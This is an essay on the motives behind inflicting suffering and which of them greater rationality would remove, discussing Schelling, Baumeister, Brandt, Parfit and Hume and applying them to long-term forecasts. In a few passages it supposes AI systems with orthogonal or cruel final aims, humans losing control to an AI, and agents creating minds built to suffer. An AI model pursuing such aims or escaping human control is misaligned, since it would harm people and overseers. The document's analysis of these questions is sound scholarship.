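# Motives for Inflicting Suffering and Which of Them Greater Rationality Would Remove

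## The motives, and what “more rational” can mean

People inflict suffering on one another, and on animals, for reasons that have little in common. Some want the victim to suffer for its own sake. Others use pain to get money, obedience or safety. A great deal of suffering is also caused by people who are pursuing something else and don't care about the harm to the people or animals affected. Psychologists, strategists and philosophers have each classified these motives for their own purposes. More recently, writers on the long-term future have asked which motives would weaken, which would persist and which might grow in agents more intelligent and more rational than people are now.

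Some writers expect reason to eliminate cruelty, while others hold that reasoning serves whatever aims an agent already has, including cruel ones. Among those who mainly consider pain as a tool, some expect a very capable agent to use it more, and others expect such an agent to find more efficient tools. Part of the disagreement is verbal, because “cruelty” and “rational” each have several meanings.

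### One flogging, seven motives

Suppose a ruler orders his guards to flog a captive. He could have any of at least seven motives, and an onlooker would see and hear the same thing whichever it was.

He might be a sadist, which here means someone who wants another being to suffer for its own sake, whatever that being has done. Any other captive would then have served as well. *Sadism and Personality Disorders*, a paper on sadistic traits, separates direct sadism, where the sadist is responsible for the pain, from vicarious sadism, where he enjoys pain that others inflict. The ruler who gives the order is a direct sadist even if others carry it out, while a courtier who comes only to watch is a vicarious one.

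Spite is wanting, as an end in itself, another agent to be worse off or its wishes to be frustrated. It usually occurs with sadism, but the two can lead to different acts. If a captive longs to be flogged for his faith, a sadist will flog him, while a ruler who only wants to thwart him will send him home unharmed. Retribution is wanting a wrongdoer to suffer because he deserves it, whether or not any good follows. It depends on believing that he is guilty, so a ruler who learns that he has the wrong man loses his reason to continue.

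The ruler may also want the captive's pain only for what it gets him. He may want other raiders to stay away (deterrence: threatening or inflicting suffering to prevent an unwanted act). He may want the captive to say where he hid the grain (coercion: threatening or inflicting suffering to make someone do or give something). Or he may want his generals to see that he is not soft (signaling: inflicting suffering to show third parties one's power, resolve or loyalty). *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the economist Thomas Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, distinguishes deterrence and coercion from brute force. Brute force is simply taking what one wants, and it works “against weeds or floods as well as against armies”, whereas the power to hurt works only on a victim who can suffer and who can avoid the suffering by giving way. On Schelling's account, raiding Comanche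 villages to make the Comanches behave was coercion, and exterminating them because somebody wanted their land was brute force, although the pain might have looked much the same.

Schelling's condition for coercion is that the victim must believe the pain will stop if he complies. A captive who thinks the ruler enjoys floggings has little reason to talk, so a sadist who also wants information makes a poor interrogator unless he can hide or restrain his enjoyment.

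Finally, the ruler may not care whether the offender suffers. Custom sets forty lashes for the offence, and stopping the sentence would take a morning's work with the clerks, so he lets it go ahead. This is indifference, which means giving suffering no weight and so accepting it as a by-product of other aims.

Sadism, spite and retribution are intrinsic motives, because the ruler wants the suffering, or the captive's defeat, for its own sake. Deterrence, coercion and signaling are instrumental, because he wants the suffering only as a means to something else. Schelling came close to this division in passing when he wrote that the purpose of hurting people, “unless sport or revenge”, must be to influence somebody's behaviour.

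Indifference fits on neither side, because the indifferent ruler wants the captive's suffering neither as an end nor as a means. Suppose a sympathetic guard secretly gives the captive a drug that removes all feeling. The sadist's purpose fails, and so does the retributive ruler's, even if neither finds out. Coercion fails too, since a man in no pain has no reason to talk. Deterrence and signaling still work, but only because the audience believes in the pain. The drug makes no difference to the indifferent ruler, because the captive's suffering played no part in his plan.

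Why people came to have a desire is separate from what they desire. In the essay *Understanding Sadism*, Buhler (2025) suggests that people came to want wrongdoers to suffer because punishing those who wronged them was advantageous over evolutionary time. Even if the desire arose this way, the person who has it still wants the suffering itself. So an agent does not stop being vengeful just by realizing that its vengefulness no longer benefits it.

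### Two tests of motive

The act looks the same from outside whatever the motive. One way to identify the motive is to offer the agent a painless substitute that achieves the same result.

| Motive | Painless substitute | The ruler's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sadism | An actor who screams as well as any captive | Refuses: he wants real pain |
| Spite | The captive loses his lands and feels no lash | Often accepts, since the captive is still worse off |
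| Retribution | Teaching after which the captive never offends again | Refuses: the captive has not had what he deserves |
| Deterrence | A wall that no raider can climb | Accepts |
| Coercion | A map that shows where the grain is | Accepts |
| Signaling | A parade that impresses the generals as much | Accepts |
| Indifference | A fine that the clerks can enter with no more work | Has no objection, but will not go to any trouble for it |

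The answer for spite is not clear-cut because spite aims at harm, which need not involve pain. A spiteful ruler could stop inflicting pain and still be satisfied, as long as his victims were made worse off in some other way.

Computer scientists formalized the test in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), using a definition of intention meant to apply to AI systems as well as people. On this definition, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause that outcome too. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. If he had been sure of getting the money anyway, he would have left the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. He would still have lit the fire if the car had been certain to burn anyway,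 so he did not intend to destroy it, just as the indifferent ruler does not intend to hurt the captive's back.

The definition counts both means and ends as intended, so one guarantee is not enough to sort all seven motives. The observer has to ask first about the pain and then about its purpose. The first question is whether the ruler would still give the order if the captive were going to suffer just as much and just as publicly without it. An indifferent ruler would, because his reasons for giving it would be unchanged, but a ruler who wants to deter raids would not. To tell the second ruler from a sadist, the observer must also ask what he would do if the raids were going to stop anyway.

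Ward and colleagues also make intention depend on what the agent believes, which points to a practical weakness, since the ruler has to trust the substitute. If he rejects the wall because he thinks raiders will climb it, his refusal is evidence that he doubts the wall would work.

The other test keeps the act the same but makes it harder to do. Researchers who study motivation in animals routinely make a rat work harder for each successive reward and note the break point at which it gives up. Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023) adapted this idea to moral motives in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*. Their example is a charity volunteer who may be there to help or to impress a date. One could send the date to work elsewhere, or lengthen the shifts, and see whether the volunteer stays.

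The experimenters tested this on simulated agents in a world of fruit trees, where a tall agent could pick fruit for a short agent that could not reach it. They trained three tall agents to dislike getting ahead of the short one, weighting that dislike at 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. They then widened the desert between two patches of fruit so that helping took the tall agent further out of its way. As the desert grew, the agent with the highest weight kept helping more than the middle one, and the agent with the lowest weight stopped helping altogether.

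Mao and colleagues drew no conclusion about the agents' morals from this, and their caution applies to cruelty too. An agent may persist because it is stubborn about everything, so a tester needs a comparison with some neutral behaviour, which Mao and colleagues had not run. They also point out that even a sincere volunteer gives up when the shifts get long enough. Their experiment concerned helping, so it doesn't show that a taste for harming would weaken in the same way as acting on it became more burdensome, though the same reasoning applies.

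In the flogging example, the indifferent ruler stops first, because he imposes the fine as soon as the lashes are a little more trouble. A ruler with an instrumental motive stops when he must give up more for the flogging than the result is worth to him, or more than the next best way to get it would require. The sadist and the retributive ruler stop when they would rather have the money than the suffering, which could be early or late. How much a ruler will give up is therefore a better measure of how strong his motive is than of what kind it is. A ruler who believes that he will lose his throne if one raid goes unpunished will give up far more for a flogging than a bored sadist will. The test reveals more about the kind of motive when the harm brings no further gain. *Everyday Sadism*, by Wray Herbert, describes such an experiment, in which only the sadists would spend time and energy for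 a chance to hurt an innocent opponent.

Mixed motives make both tests unreliable. Schelling thought that in war the motives “can be mixed and confused”, and Ward and colleagues refine their definition for agents who have several reasons, none sufficient alone. Suppose the ruler hates the captive, wants to deter raiders and wants to impress his generals, and satisfying each motive is worth 4 to him. If the flogging has drawbacks that he weighs at 7, he comes out 5 ahead. If he is then offered the wall, which deters the raiders without a flogging, he gains only 4 by accepting it instead, so he still flogs the captive and the observer wrongly concludes that deterrence played no part. If the drawbacks are 10, he comes out 2 ahead by flogging and 4 ahead by taking the wall, so he takes the wall and the observer wrongly concludes that deterrence was his only motive. To recover the real mixture,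 an observer would have to offer substitutes in combination and vary the size of the drawbacks.

Asking the ruler about his motive does not help much. Buhler quotes a 2019 review of revenge by Jackson and colleagues, which found that people cite deterrence when asked to justify revenge. Yet when they decide how severe a punishment should be, they give more weight to how bad the offence was than to what would prevent another. In economic games, they also take revenge on partners they know they will never meet again. The reviewers suspected that people come up with the deterrence justification afterwards. Questionnaires can also fail to distinguish motives. Buhler points out that a person with a purely instrumental motive could truthfully agree with “I have humiliated others to keep them in line”, an item on one scale of sadistic impulses. Similarly, a spectator who seems to enjoy a bull's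 suffering might instead enjoy the skill and danger of the bullfight and have no feeling for the bull.

Buhler does not conclude that sadism is an illusion. He looks for cases where other explanations fail, such as torturers who pick strangers, work in secret and mean to kill the victim soon afterwards, or internet users who send flashing images to people with epilepsy. A secret torturer of strangers has nobody to deter or impress. These cases seem enough to show that sadism exists, but not how much of ordinary cruelty it explains.

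### Other ways of drawing the lines

Writers on these subjects define their terms differently. Buhler defines sadism as an intrinsic preference for more suffering, at least in some contexts, including the wish that people suffer because they deserve it. His definition does not require the sadist to take pleasure in the suffering, but clinical definitions usually do. For example, *Psychopathy and Sadism*, a systematic review, defines sadism as a tendency to derive pleasure from others' suffering. Researchers on conflict between AI systems, such as Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, count vengefulness as a kind of spite, so a vengeful ruler they would call spiteful is a sadist by Buhler's definition.

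This report uses "sadism" and "spite" more narrowly, excluding the wish that people suffer because they deserve it, and treats that wish separately as retribution. Retribution rests on beliefs about guilt and responsibility, which argument and evidence can influence. A sadist's wish to see suffering doesn't depend on such beliefs. Grouping the two together would hide one of the places where greater rationality is most likely to make a difference.

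The best-known scheme in psychology is Roy Baumeister's, which traces what people call evil to four roots: material gain (which he calls instrumental), threatened egotism, idealism and sadism. Threatened egotism is the rage someone feels when a person or event challenges his high opinion of himself. In *Human Evil* (reposted in 2020), Baumeister ranks the roots by how a victim fares, which more or less applies the substitute test from the victim's side. A robber will take money and leave. A man with wounded pride may stop once he has had satisfaction. Idealists are harder to bargain with, since many believe a sacred goal requires the victim's death. A sadist is the worst to face, because the suffering itself rewards him.

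These roots do not match the seven motives neatly. Baumeister himself has classified wounded pride in two ways. *Human Evil* treats it as a motive for violence as a means to an end, but Baumeister and Campbell (1999), in *The Intrinsic Appeal of Evil*, listed it with sadism and thrill-seeking as a source of intrinsic satisfaction in violent acts. The substitute test suggests that both can be right about different people. Someone who would settle for a public apology wanted his standing back, so his motive was instrumental, while someone who will settle for nothing but the insulter's ruin is spiteful. Idealism can also have different roots, since an inquisitor may think that heretics deserve to burn, or that burning a few will save many souls.

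Baumeister's scheme does not list indifference as a separate root of evil. *The root causes of evil*, a course page that summarises a 2004 chapter by Baumeister and Vohs, puts neglect by corporations that ruin lives for profit under instrumentality. Profit is the goal in such cases, but the suffering is not a means to it, because the company would make the same profit if nobody suffered.

Baumeister, Smart and Boden (1996), in *The Dark Side of High Self-Esteem*, started from the premise that only a minority of human violence is rational, instrumental behaviour aimed at material rewards. From their review of research on aggression and crime, they concluded that violence most commonly comes from threatened egotism, and that low self-esteem is not an important cause. If their premise is right, there is a lot of non-instrumental violence that greater rationality might reduce, but not all of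 it results from error. A man who hits someone in a temper and regrets it has acted against his own aims, but it is not obvious that a man who plans a murder for years out of hatred has done so.

### Three senses of “more rational”

Means-end rationality is choosing effective and efficient means to one's aims and keeping those aims consistent. An agent that gets better at this gives up cruelty that works against its own purposes, such as a flogging that starts a revolt. Much everyday violence may be self-defeating in this way. Baumeister argues that alcohol and intense emotion cause violence by weakening self-control, and that stronger restraints could reduce violence even if all four roots remained. But self-control also helps a torturer wait until nobody is looking, and a sadist with better means-end rationality causes more suffering at less risk to himself. Whether an agent would give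 up cruelty used for deterrence, coercion or signaling depends on whether pain is in fact the best tool available, and means-end rationality does not settle that in advance. Consistency gives an agent some reason to change when its aims conflict, as when a ruler wants both to torment his subjects and to have their love, but it does not determine which aim he should drop.

Epistemic rationality is holding beliefs that fit the evidence. It removes any flogging that rests on a mistake, such as the belief that an innocent captive is guilty, that a captive knows where the grain is, or that public floggings deter raiders. It can also lead to more floggings, if a ruler who had thought them useless learns that they work. A ruler who mistakenly believes that captives from the hills barely feel pain, and who stops when he learns otherwise, already gave suffering some weight. Better beliefs need not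 change a truly indifferent ruler, who can learn everything about hill people's pain and carry on as before.

An agent is substantively rational if its final aims, the things it wants for their own sake and plans towards, are themselves reasonable. Philosophers have long disputed whether aims can be unreasonable at all. If they can, and if wanting a creature to suffer for no further reason is unreasonable, then a fully rational agent is by definition not a sadist. Full rationality would also rule out indifference if anyone's suffering gives every rational agent some reason to prevent it. Retribution might remain as a motive, because some philosophers think it entirely reasonable to want the guilty to suffer.

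Which motives greater rationality would remove therefore depends on the kind of rationality. Better means-end reasoning would not remove sadism, and better evidence would do little to weaken it, but substantive rationality would remove it, if there is such a thing. Whether deterrence remains a motive, by contrast, depends on whether the facts support it. Proving that substantively rational agents are kind would not be enough to predict that future agents will be kind. Intelligence, as people usually measure it, is mostly skill at planning and finding out the truth, and one would still have to show that agents who are very good at these tend to become substantively rational.

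### What forecasts take for granted

Forecasts of the long-term future often assume that wiser agents will be kinder. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz rely partly on such an expectation when they argue that reducing the risk of human extinction is good on balance. If the assumption holds for some motives but not others, a forecaster needs to know which motives would cause most of the damage.

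S-risks are risks of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has yet occurred. Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, divides them into three classes. Agential s-risks come from agents who intend harm. Incidental s-risks arise when an efficient way to reach some goal happens to cause a lot of suffering. Baumann illustrates these with factory farming, though he does not think it is large enough to count as an s-risk. Natural s-risks, such as wild animals suffering on many planets, involve no powerful agent, and so no motive that greater rationality could remove.

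Baumann's distinction between agential and incidental harm is close to the one between deliberate and indifferent harm, but it differs from the one between intrinsic and instrumental motives. He counts sadism, tribal hatred and vengeance as agential risks, along with threats made in war, which are usually instrumental. His incidental risks include experiments on sentient beings for the sake of knowledge. Some of these fit under indifference, but in a study of pain itself, the experimenter needs the subject to hurt, so the suffering is a means. He also classes as incidental the harm caused by agents who would prefer to avoid the suffering but will not give up enough to do so. These agents are not strictly indifferent, since they would give up something, and they could act differently if the painless alternative required less sacrifice.

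A forecast that sadism will fade therefore covers only part of Baumann's agential class and none of his incidental class. Even the harm from sadism may not shrink in proportion to the number of sadists. Baumann hopes that sadists will be quite rare among future agents, but he thinks new technology could conceivably multiply the harm that sadistic acts can do.

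## The view that reason removes cruelty

People who expect reason to remove cruelty give several independent arguments. One is that cruelty often depends on false beliefs about the victim. Another is that some cruel desires would fade in anyone who faced all the facts. Some philosophers go further and hold that wanting a creature's agony is irrational in itself, however well informed the person is. Others argue from history that violence fell as people learned to think more abstractly. Together these arguments support the prediction that agents wiser than people today will seldom want others to suffer.

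### Cruelty that rests on mistakes

The people who burned witches believed that the accused had killed children and cattle by magic. Anyone who gives up that belief loses that reason for burning them. Much cruelty seems to depend on believing that the victims feel very little, that they are guilty, or that they can prosper only at our expense.

It is still uncertain whether some victims feel anything. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, cite an estimate by the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, that there is an 80% probability that cows are conscious. They expect later agents to know more about consciousness, perhaps with the help of machines that let one being sample another's experiences. They also think that compromise and cooperation usually benefit everyone involved. Even two agents who care nothing for each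 other may prefer a deal to a war, because fighting harms both.

The argument is strongest for cases in which people punish the innocent or do harm in ignorance. Even then, the false belief may be an excuse for the harm rather than its cause. A slave owner has a motive to believe that slaves feel little, and if a doctor proves him wrong, he can decide that they are dangerous instead. A perfectly honest reasoner in his position would accept neither excuse, but he would still have a profit motive for keeping slaves.

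Sadism is a harder case for this view, because a sadist needs accurate beliefs about pain. If he thinks lobsters feel nothing, he has no reason to torment them, but he gains one if a biologist convinces him that they feel pain. Knowing what people fear and how much they can endure also helps him hurt them. He could use a machine for sampling other beings' experiences to check that his victims were suffering, though the same machine might horrify a careless farmer into changing his methods.

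### Brandt's test

The philosopher Richard Brandt thought that facts could correct desires as well as beliefs. He developed this idea in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), and Sennett explains and criticises it in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*. Brandt was interested in desires for things wanted for their own sake. His test for such a desire was whether it would persist if the person put all thought of consequences out of mind. He called the desire irrational if it would not survive “vivid awareness of knowable propositions”, and rational otherwise.

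Brandt called the test cognitive psychotherapy, although Sennett warns that it is not the treatment of that name. The person goes over the relevant facts repeatedly, “in an ideally vivid way, and at an appropriate time”. Nobody may influence him through prestige, words such as “wicked”, rewards, punishments or artificial relaxation. Brandt excluded these because they could bring in somebody else's values, and he wanted any change to come from facts and logic alone. He meant the test to guide real decisions. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) discusses the example of a Harvard professor with an offer from Los Angeles who asks himself whether he would prefer the new job after cognitive psychotherapy.

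It isn't obvious why facts should change a desire that doesn't depend on consequences. Brandt's answer came from the psychology of learning. People acquire many likings by association, and Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, describes three ways in which Brandt thought they could lose them:

- In counterconditioning, something unpleasant takes the place of the pleasant thing that a person had learned to associate with an experience.
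- In inhibition, the pleasant thing stops accompanying the experience, which gradually loses its appeal.
- In discrimination, the person reminds himself how the thing in front of him differs from the thing he originally liked or disliked.

Piper considers discrimination the most important for Brandt's argument. It deals with desires caused by overgeneralising, as when someone bitten once by a dog assumes that all dogs bite. Brandt also distrusted desires that came from false beliefs, from advertising or cultural bias instead of experience, or from severe childhood deprivation. For instance, a craving for power might come from having had none as a child.

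A man who enjoys humiliating soldiers might find that he wants to do it even when he ignores anything else he could gain, which makes it the kind of desire Brandt had in mind. He then remembers that he acquired the taste as a boy, after a soldier beat his father and he later saw that soldier disgraced. Whenever he feels the urge, he reminds himself that the recruit in front of him is a different man who has done him no harm, and he pictures how the recruit will feel. After enough repetitions the urge may fade. Brandt would then say the urge had been irrational, and the man would have lost it without being told it was wrong.

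A sadist who enjoys anyone's pain has not generalised from an untypical case, so discrimination has nothing to correct. The most relevant fact is how much the victim suffers, and he already pictures that vividly and often for pleasure. If likings grow by association, picturing it more may even strengthen his. Piper has a similar doubt about people who want to be rich because they grew up poor. Thinking about their early poverty may make them prouder of their money and no less fond of it. A sadist who traces his cruelty to childhood beatings might likewise conclude that he is owed some enjoyment.

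The test is more likely to remove cruelty in a sadist who also has some sympathy. Brandt believed that a fully rational person would remain benevolent. He argued that children show sympathy in their second year, supposedly before they could have learned it, and that responses that appear so early are hard to extinguish. If the sadist has such a response, vivid facts about the victim could arouse it, and his discomfort might then countercondition his desire to cause suffering. This seems quite plausible for people who are cruel out of habit or at a distance.

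Whether reason removes cruelty depends on what the person is like to begin with. Piper points out that if cognitive psychotherapy extinguished someone's benevolence, Brandt would have to say that benevolence was irrational for that person. And if sympathy survives because it is acquired early, a taste for cruelty acquired early should survive too. Brandt accepted that some desires are “so firmly learned at an early age” that nothing will extinguish them, and that they are rational by his definition.

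Sennett thinks this concession seriously damages the theory. On Brandt's definition, an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing his job, family and friends has a rational desire to drink. Sennett suggests sorting desires into three groups instead. Desires that the facts would weaken are irrational, those they would create or strengthen are rational, and those they would not affect are neither. This helps with the alcoholic but not with the worst sadist, whose taste for pain would count as rational if vivid information strengthened it.

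Sennett also questions Brandt's evidence. Many of the therapies that change people's desires combine facts with relaxation or hypnosis, so their success doesn't show what facts can do alone. Drugs and conditioning also change desires, but nobody concludes that a desire was mistaken because a drug removed it. In *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of the same volume, Piper argues that Brandt's test separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, which is not the same as separating rational desires from irrational ones.

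A forecaster needs to know which desires would fade, and can ignore how they are labeled. Brandt's theory gives some reason to expect informed agents to lose cruel desires that they picked up by accident, but only if they go through the exercise. A sadist who is attached to his pleasures and expects the exercise to work has a good reason to avoid it.

Loeb (1995) describes Peter Railton's related view that a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he were fully informed and made no errors of reasoning. A fully informed sadist might well want to be rid of his sadism if he would lose his friends or his freedom because of it. But then his reason for changing is his own good, and that reason is much weaker if his victims are powerless and nobody else will punish him.

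### Indifference to future Tuesdays

Brandt did not claim that any desire was irrational because of what it was a desire for. Derek Parfit's best-known example on this subject, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), suggests that some are. Parfit imagined a man who cares in the normal way about his future pleasures and pains, except that he doesn't care at all about what will happen to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day, even though he knows that when Tuesday comes he will mind the pain as much as anyone would. He also knows that he will be the one who suffers, and that Tuesday is just a name in a calendar.

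Most people who hear the example think the man is irrational, although he has made no factual mistake and chooses effective means to what he wants. If they are right, an aim can be unreasonable in itself. That is a problem for subjectivists, who think a person's reasons for acting depend on what he wants, or would want if he were informed and consistent. Parfit used the case to argue against them. This was part of what Chappell, in *Parfit's Ethics*, describes as a central concern with objectivity in ethics and practical rationality.

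So far the argument concerns only a person's own pain, and it needs a further step to cover cruelty. The man seems irrational because the day of the week makes no difference to how bad the pain is, but neither does who feels it. Someone who would let a stranger be tortured to spare himself a pinprick therefore seems to be making the same kind of mistake. A sadist's mistake would be worse, because he counts the stranger's agony as a gain.

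Parfit prepared for this step by attacking the theory that each person has most reason to do whatever would be best for himself. In *Rationality and Time* (1984), he observed that many people who reject that theory still accept its claim that nobody should care less about a pain merely because it is further in the future. In *Reasons and Persons*, he asked why someone who insists on being neutral between times should refuse to be neutral between people.

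An egoist can answer that the difference between one person and another is real, while Tuesday is only a label. The man who books an agonising operation for Tuesday will undergo it himself, but a torturer will never feel what his victim feels. The egoist can therefore call the man irrational and still deny having any reason to care about strangers. Parfit replied that the difference between people is less deep than it seems, because a person's connection to his future self is a matter of degree. This theory of personal identity is controversial, and the argument against cruelty is much weaker without it.

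The philosopher Sharon Street has defended indifference to future Tuesdays. According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post replying to her, she distinguishes two ways of understanding the case. In one, the indifferent man's preferences change at midnight, so his earlier and later selves are in conflict, and on Monday he schemes to make his Tuesday self suffer. This version already somewhat resembles a torturer with a victim. Someone who is sure that the Monday self is irrational may then find it easier to say the same of the torturer. But a sceptic can instead conclude that the Monday self, like a torturer, is merely ruthless.

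Even if the argument extends to other people, it doesn't show that very intelligent agents will be kind. Parfit's man has no false beliefs and no trouble planning, so more information or better planning would not cure him. Optimists have to add that an agent clever enough to discover difficult mathematical truths would also discover that suffering is bad, and would act on that. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final aim, do not think this follows.

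### The escalator of reason

Optimists can reply that people have become less cruel as they have learned to reason better. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has declined over history, partly because of what he called the escalator of reason. The image comes from the philosopher Peter Singer, who compared reasoning to an escalator because people who get on may end up going further than they meant to.

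On this account, argument pushes people towards impartiality. A man who wants others to respect his interests can't persuade them just by saying the interests are his. He has to offer a reason they could accept, such as that being beaten hurts, and the same reason then applies to them. If he wants to be consistent, he will find it hard to apply it only to his own tribe. Abstract thinking also makes it easier to look at a feud from outside and treat it as a problem to solve rather than a contest to win. Pinker connected this with the Flynn effect, the large rise in average IQ scores over the twentieth century, much of it on tests of abstract reasoning.

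Pinker himself gave several other explanations for the decline. States took over the punishment of violence. Trade gave people a reason to keep foreigners alive. Women gained influence, and literacy and travel acquainted people with lives unlike their own. A state that reliably hangs murderers could reduce killing even if people reasoned no better than before. Many of these changes happened as schooling spread, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline is due to reasoning. A few enormous wars account for a large share of war deaths, so even several decades without one could be luck.

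Counting animals changes the assessment again. Brauner and Grosse-Holz believe that people's moral concern has widened over time, from family to nation to all humans, but they admit that there is little hard evidence for this and that there are some counterexamples. They also note that meat consumption per head has risen for over fifty years. One critic of their work imagines a forecaster in 1921 who relied on moral progress and predicted no great increase in the suffering that humans cause. Factory farming would have proved that forecaster badly wrong.

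A recent online debate concerned whether the trend would continue beyond humans. In a public conversation with Nate Soares, the economist Scott Sumner claimed that agents have tended to become more ethical as they became more intelligent, and he was cautiously hopeful that AI systems would too. *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?*, a response to Sumner, splits his claim into two parts. The writer gives a probability of over 90% to the first, that the entities that dominate the world will cooperate with one another and have an ethical system at least as advanced as ours. The writer is much less confident in the second, that these entities will also cooperate with humans.

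One reason is that the evidence for the second part is harder to interpret. Economic progress shows up in fairly objective measures such as life expectancy, but people judge whether moral concern has widened in the right direction by their current moral standards, so a series of passing fashions could look just as good to them as real progress. Another reason is that intelligence may not have caused the widening. Most people know that there are ethical objections to the way farmed chickens live, but the writer thinks they respond mainly to price. On this view, people have become somewhat kinder to animals because they are richer and can afford to be, not because they are cleverer. A commenter added that intelligence is not a single ability, and that no one can generalise about morality from humans to AI systems built on language models.

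If the sacrifice required matters this much, more capable agents might well be kind whenever kindness requires little sacrifice. That would help the victims of indifference but not the victims of sadists, because sadists want to cause pain.

### A forecast about what future agents will want

Brauner and Grosse-Holz make the most explicit forecast. They compare the preferences of the agents who will shape the long-term future with those we would have after an ideal process of reflection. They consider only preferences about the wider world, not what agents want for themselves. If the two sets of preferences are parallel, future agents will want what we would want after such reflection. If they are orthogonal, future agents will care about things we regard as neutral and be neutral about the things we value. If they are anti-parallel, future agents will value exactly what we disvalue.

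Brauner and Grosse-Holz first suppose that future agents care about moral reflection. These agents should be better at it than we are, since they will probably be more intelligent and rational, and will have more knowledge, better philosophy and more time. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that these agents' preferences would tend to be parallel to the ones we would reach on reflection. If future agents do not reflect, perhaps because humans have lost control to an AI system or human values have drifted, their preferences would be more likely to end up orthogonal than anti-parallel, because few of the many possible things to want are the exact opposite of what we want. For example, an AI system that only wants to make paperclips has no particular objection to flourishing lives.

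This second step works best for preferences that change at random, and hatred is not a random preference. Someone who hates a person cares how that person's life goes, as a friend would, but wants it to go badly. A creature that already keeps track of how others are faring could perhaps come to want them to suffer more easily than it could come to want paperclips. So the large number of possible preferences doesn't by itself show that cruel ones will be rare among our descendants.

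Brauner and Grosse-Holz also think that most people today intend to help others more than they intend to harm them, though they acknowledge that sadistic, hateful and vengeful preferences exist. As evidence, they note that societies have rules against hurting certain others and none against helping them. They think people cause a lot of suffering, but mostly because they are indifferent or lazy. They admit that all this is hard to quantify.

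Even rare cruel preferences could do a great deal of harm. Brauner and Grosse-Holz say that an agent might create minds designed to feel as much agony as possible, out of sadism or for strategic reasons, and that this would probably produce much more suffering for the same resources than harm caused as a side effect. They expect future agents to devote far more resources to creating happiness. They estimated whether our descendants would relieve more suffering elsewhere in the universe than they caused, assuming that 40 times as many resources would go to parallel aims as to anti-parallel ones. The critic who invented the 1921 forecaster accepts the rest of that estimate but thinks the ratio should be 10 at most, which is enough to reverse the result. Agents who mean well may still try to fill the universe with life, and a lot of that life may suffer.

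The critic argues that parallel preferences are not always safe. Any civilisation that lasts long enough to settle other planets will probably have a strong bias towards existence, and may keep it through much reflection. So even if future people understand ethics better than we do and manage the future better than we would, it could still contain more suffering than any happiness could make up for. The critic gives special weight to preventing suffering, and someone who thinks that enough happiness can outweigh any amount of agony will find this possibility less worrying.

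Brauner and Grosse-Holz recognise that orthogonal preferences can be dangerous too. Conservationists don't want wild animals to suffer, and people who want to reduce that suffering don't object to ecosystems themselves, but the two groups will often disagree about whether to preserve a habitat. Brauner and Grosse-Holz see more room for compromise here than between people who want opposite things, but compromise requires that somebody with power cares about the animals.

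Brauner and Grosse-Holz make their most important concession when they ask whether humanity should survive so that wiser descendants can decide whether to settle space. If those descendants concluded that settling it would do more harm than good, they could stay at home. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this option adds fairly little to the value of survival. In one model, where the value of the future had a 90% confidence interval from −0.9 to 0.9, the option was worth only 0.07. Descendants who would hold back for moral reasons would have settled space fairly humanely anyway. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think most of the expected harm comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who would not hold back.

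## The view that reason leaves final aims alone

Someone who wants to fill the universe with suffering could still be an excellent planner, and philosophers in the tradition of David Hume hold that nothing about planning well would change what he wants. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argued that people use reason to discover what is true and what leads to what, but that reason does not set their final aims. He accepted the extreme consequence that a man who would let the whole world perish to spare his finger a scratch makes no mistake of reasoning.

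### What reason can correct

Hume argued that reasoning can show a belief to be false because a belief represents the world, whereas a desire to see someone in pain represents nothing and so can't be false. He allowed that people loosely call a desire unreasonable when it rests on a false belief, or when someone chooses means that will not work, but he thought the mistake in both cases is in the belief. If a jailer who plays loud music to torment his prisoners learns that one of them is deaf, he may take away that man's blankets instead. Reasoning has then corrected his belief and his choice of means, but not his desire to torment the man.

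Later Humeans distinguish beliefs from desires by what should change when they don't match the facts. A rational person changes a belief that doesn't match the facts, but a desire that doesn't match them gives him some reason to change the facts instead. A sadist who discovers that everyone around him is content has learned only that his desire is unsatisfied.

People do seem to argue themselves out of final aims. A man who has hunted all his life for the sake of hunting may read about how deer die and never hunt again. A Humean will say, often plausibly, that the man already disliked causing pain and hadn't known how much of it hunting caused. But a Humean can explain any such change by supposing that an earlier desire caused it, so these cases are weak evidence for or against Hume's view.

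### The ideally coherent Caligula

Most real sadists have false beliefs and conflicting aims, which makes it hard to tell whether their cruelty is itself a mistake. The philosopher Allan Gibbard therefore imagined an "ideally coherent Caligula", named after the Roman emperor whom ancient writers accused of great cruelty. His only final aim is to make others suffer, and he knows all the relevant facts and plans without error. A real torturer may love his daughter or pride himself on being fair, and a critic can appeal to that, but Gibbard's emperor cares even about his own health and safety only because he has to be alive to hurt people.

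Sharon Street, who also defended indifference to future Tuesdays, argues that such an agent may have no reason to stop. *Objectivity and Truth* (2010), a series of blog posts on her article of that name, sets out her theory, constructivism. On this theory, a fact is a reason for someone to act if his judgement that it is one withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of his other judgements about reasons.

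Suppose a torturer judges that a prisoner's screams are a reason to burn him. If the torturer also judges that his daughter's pain is a reason to help her, simply because it hurts, the two judgements conflict and he may have to give one up. The emperor makes no judgement of the second kind. His judgement about the screams fits everything else he thinks, so on Street's theory he has a reason to burn the prisoner.

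Kantians deny that such an emperor could exist, because they think that anyone who acts for reasons is already committed to some moral values. Alan Gewirth, for example, argued that an agent must claim a right to freedom and well-being, because it needs them to achieve anything. It can base this claim only on being an agent with purposes. Its victims are also agents with purposes, so to be consistent it must respect their rights too.

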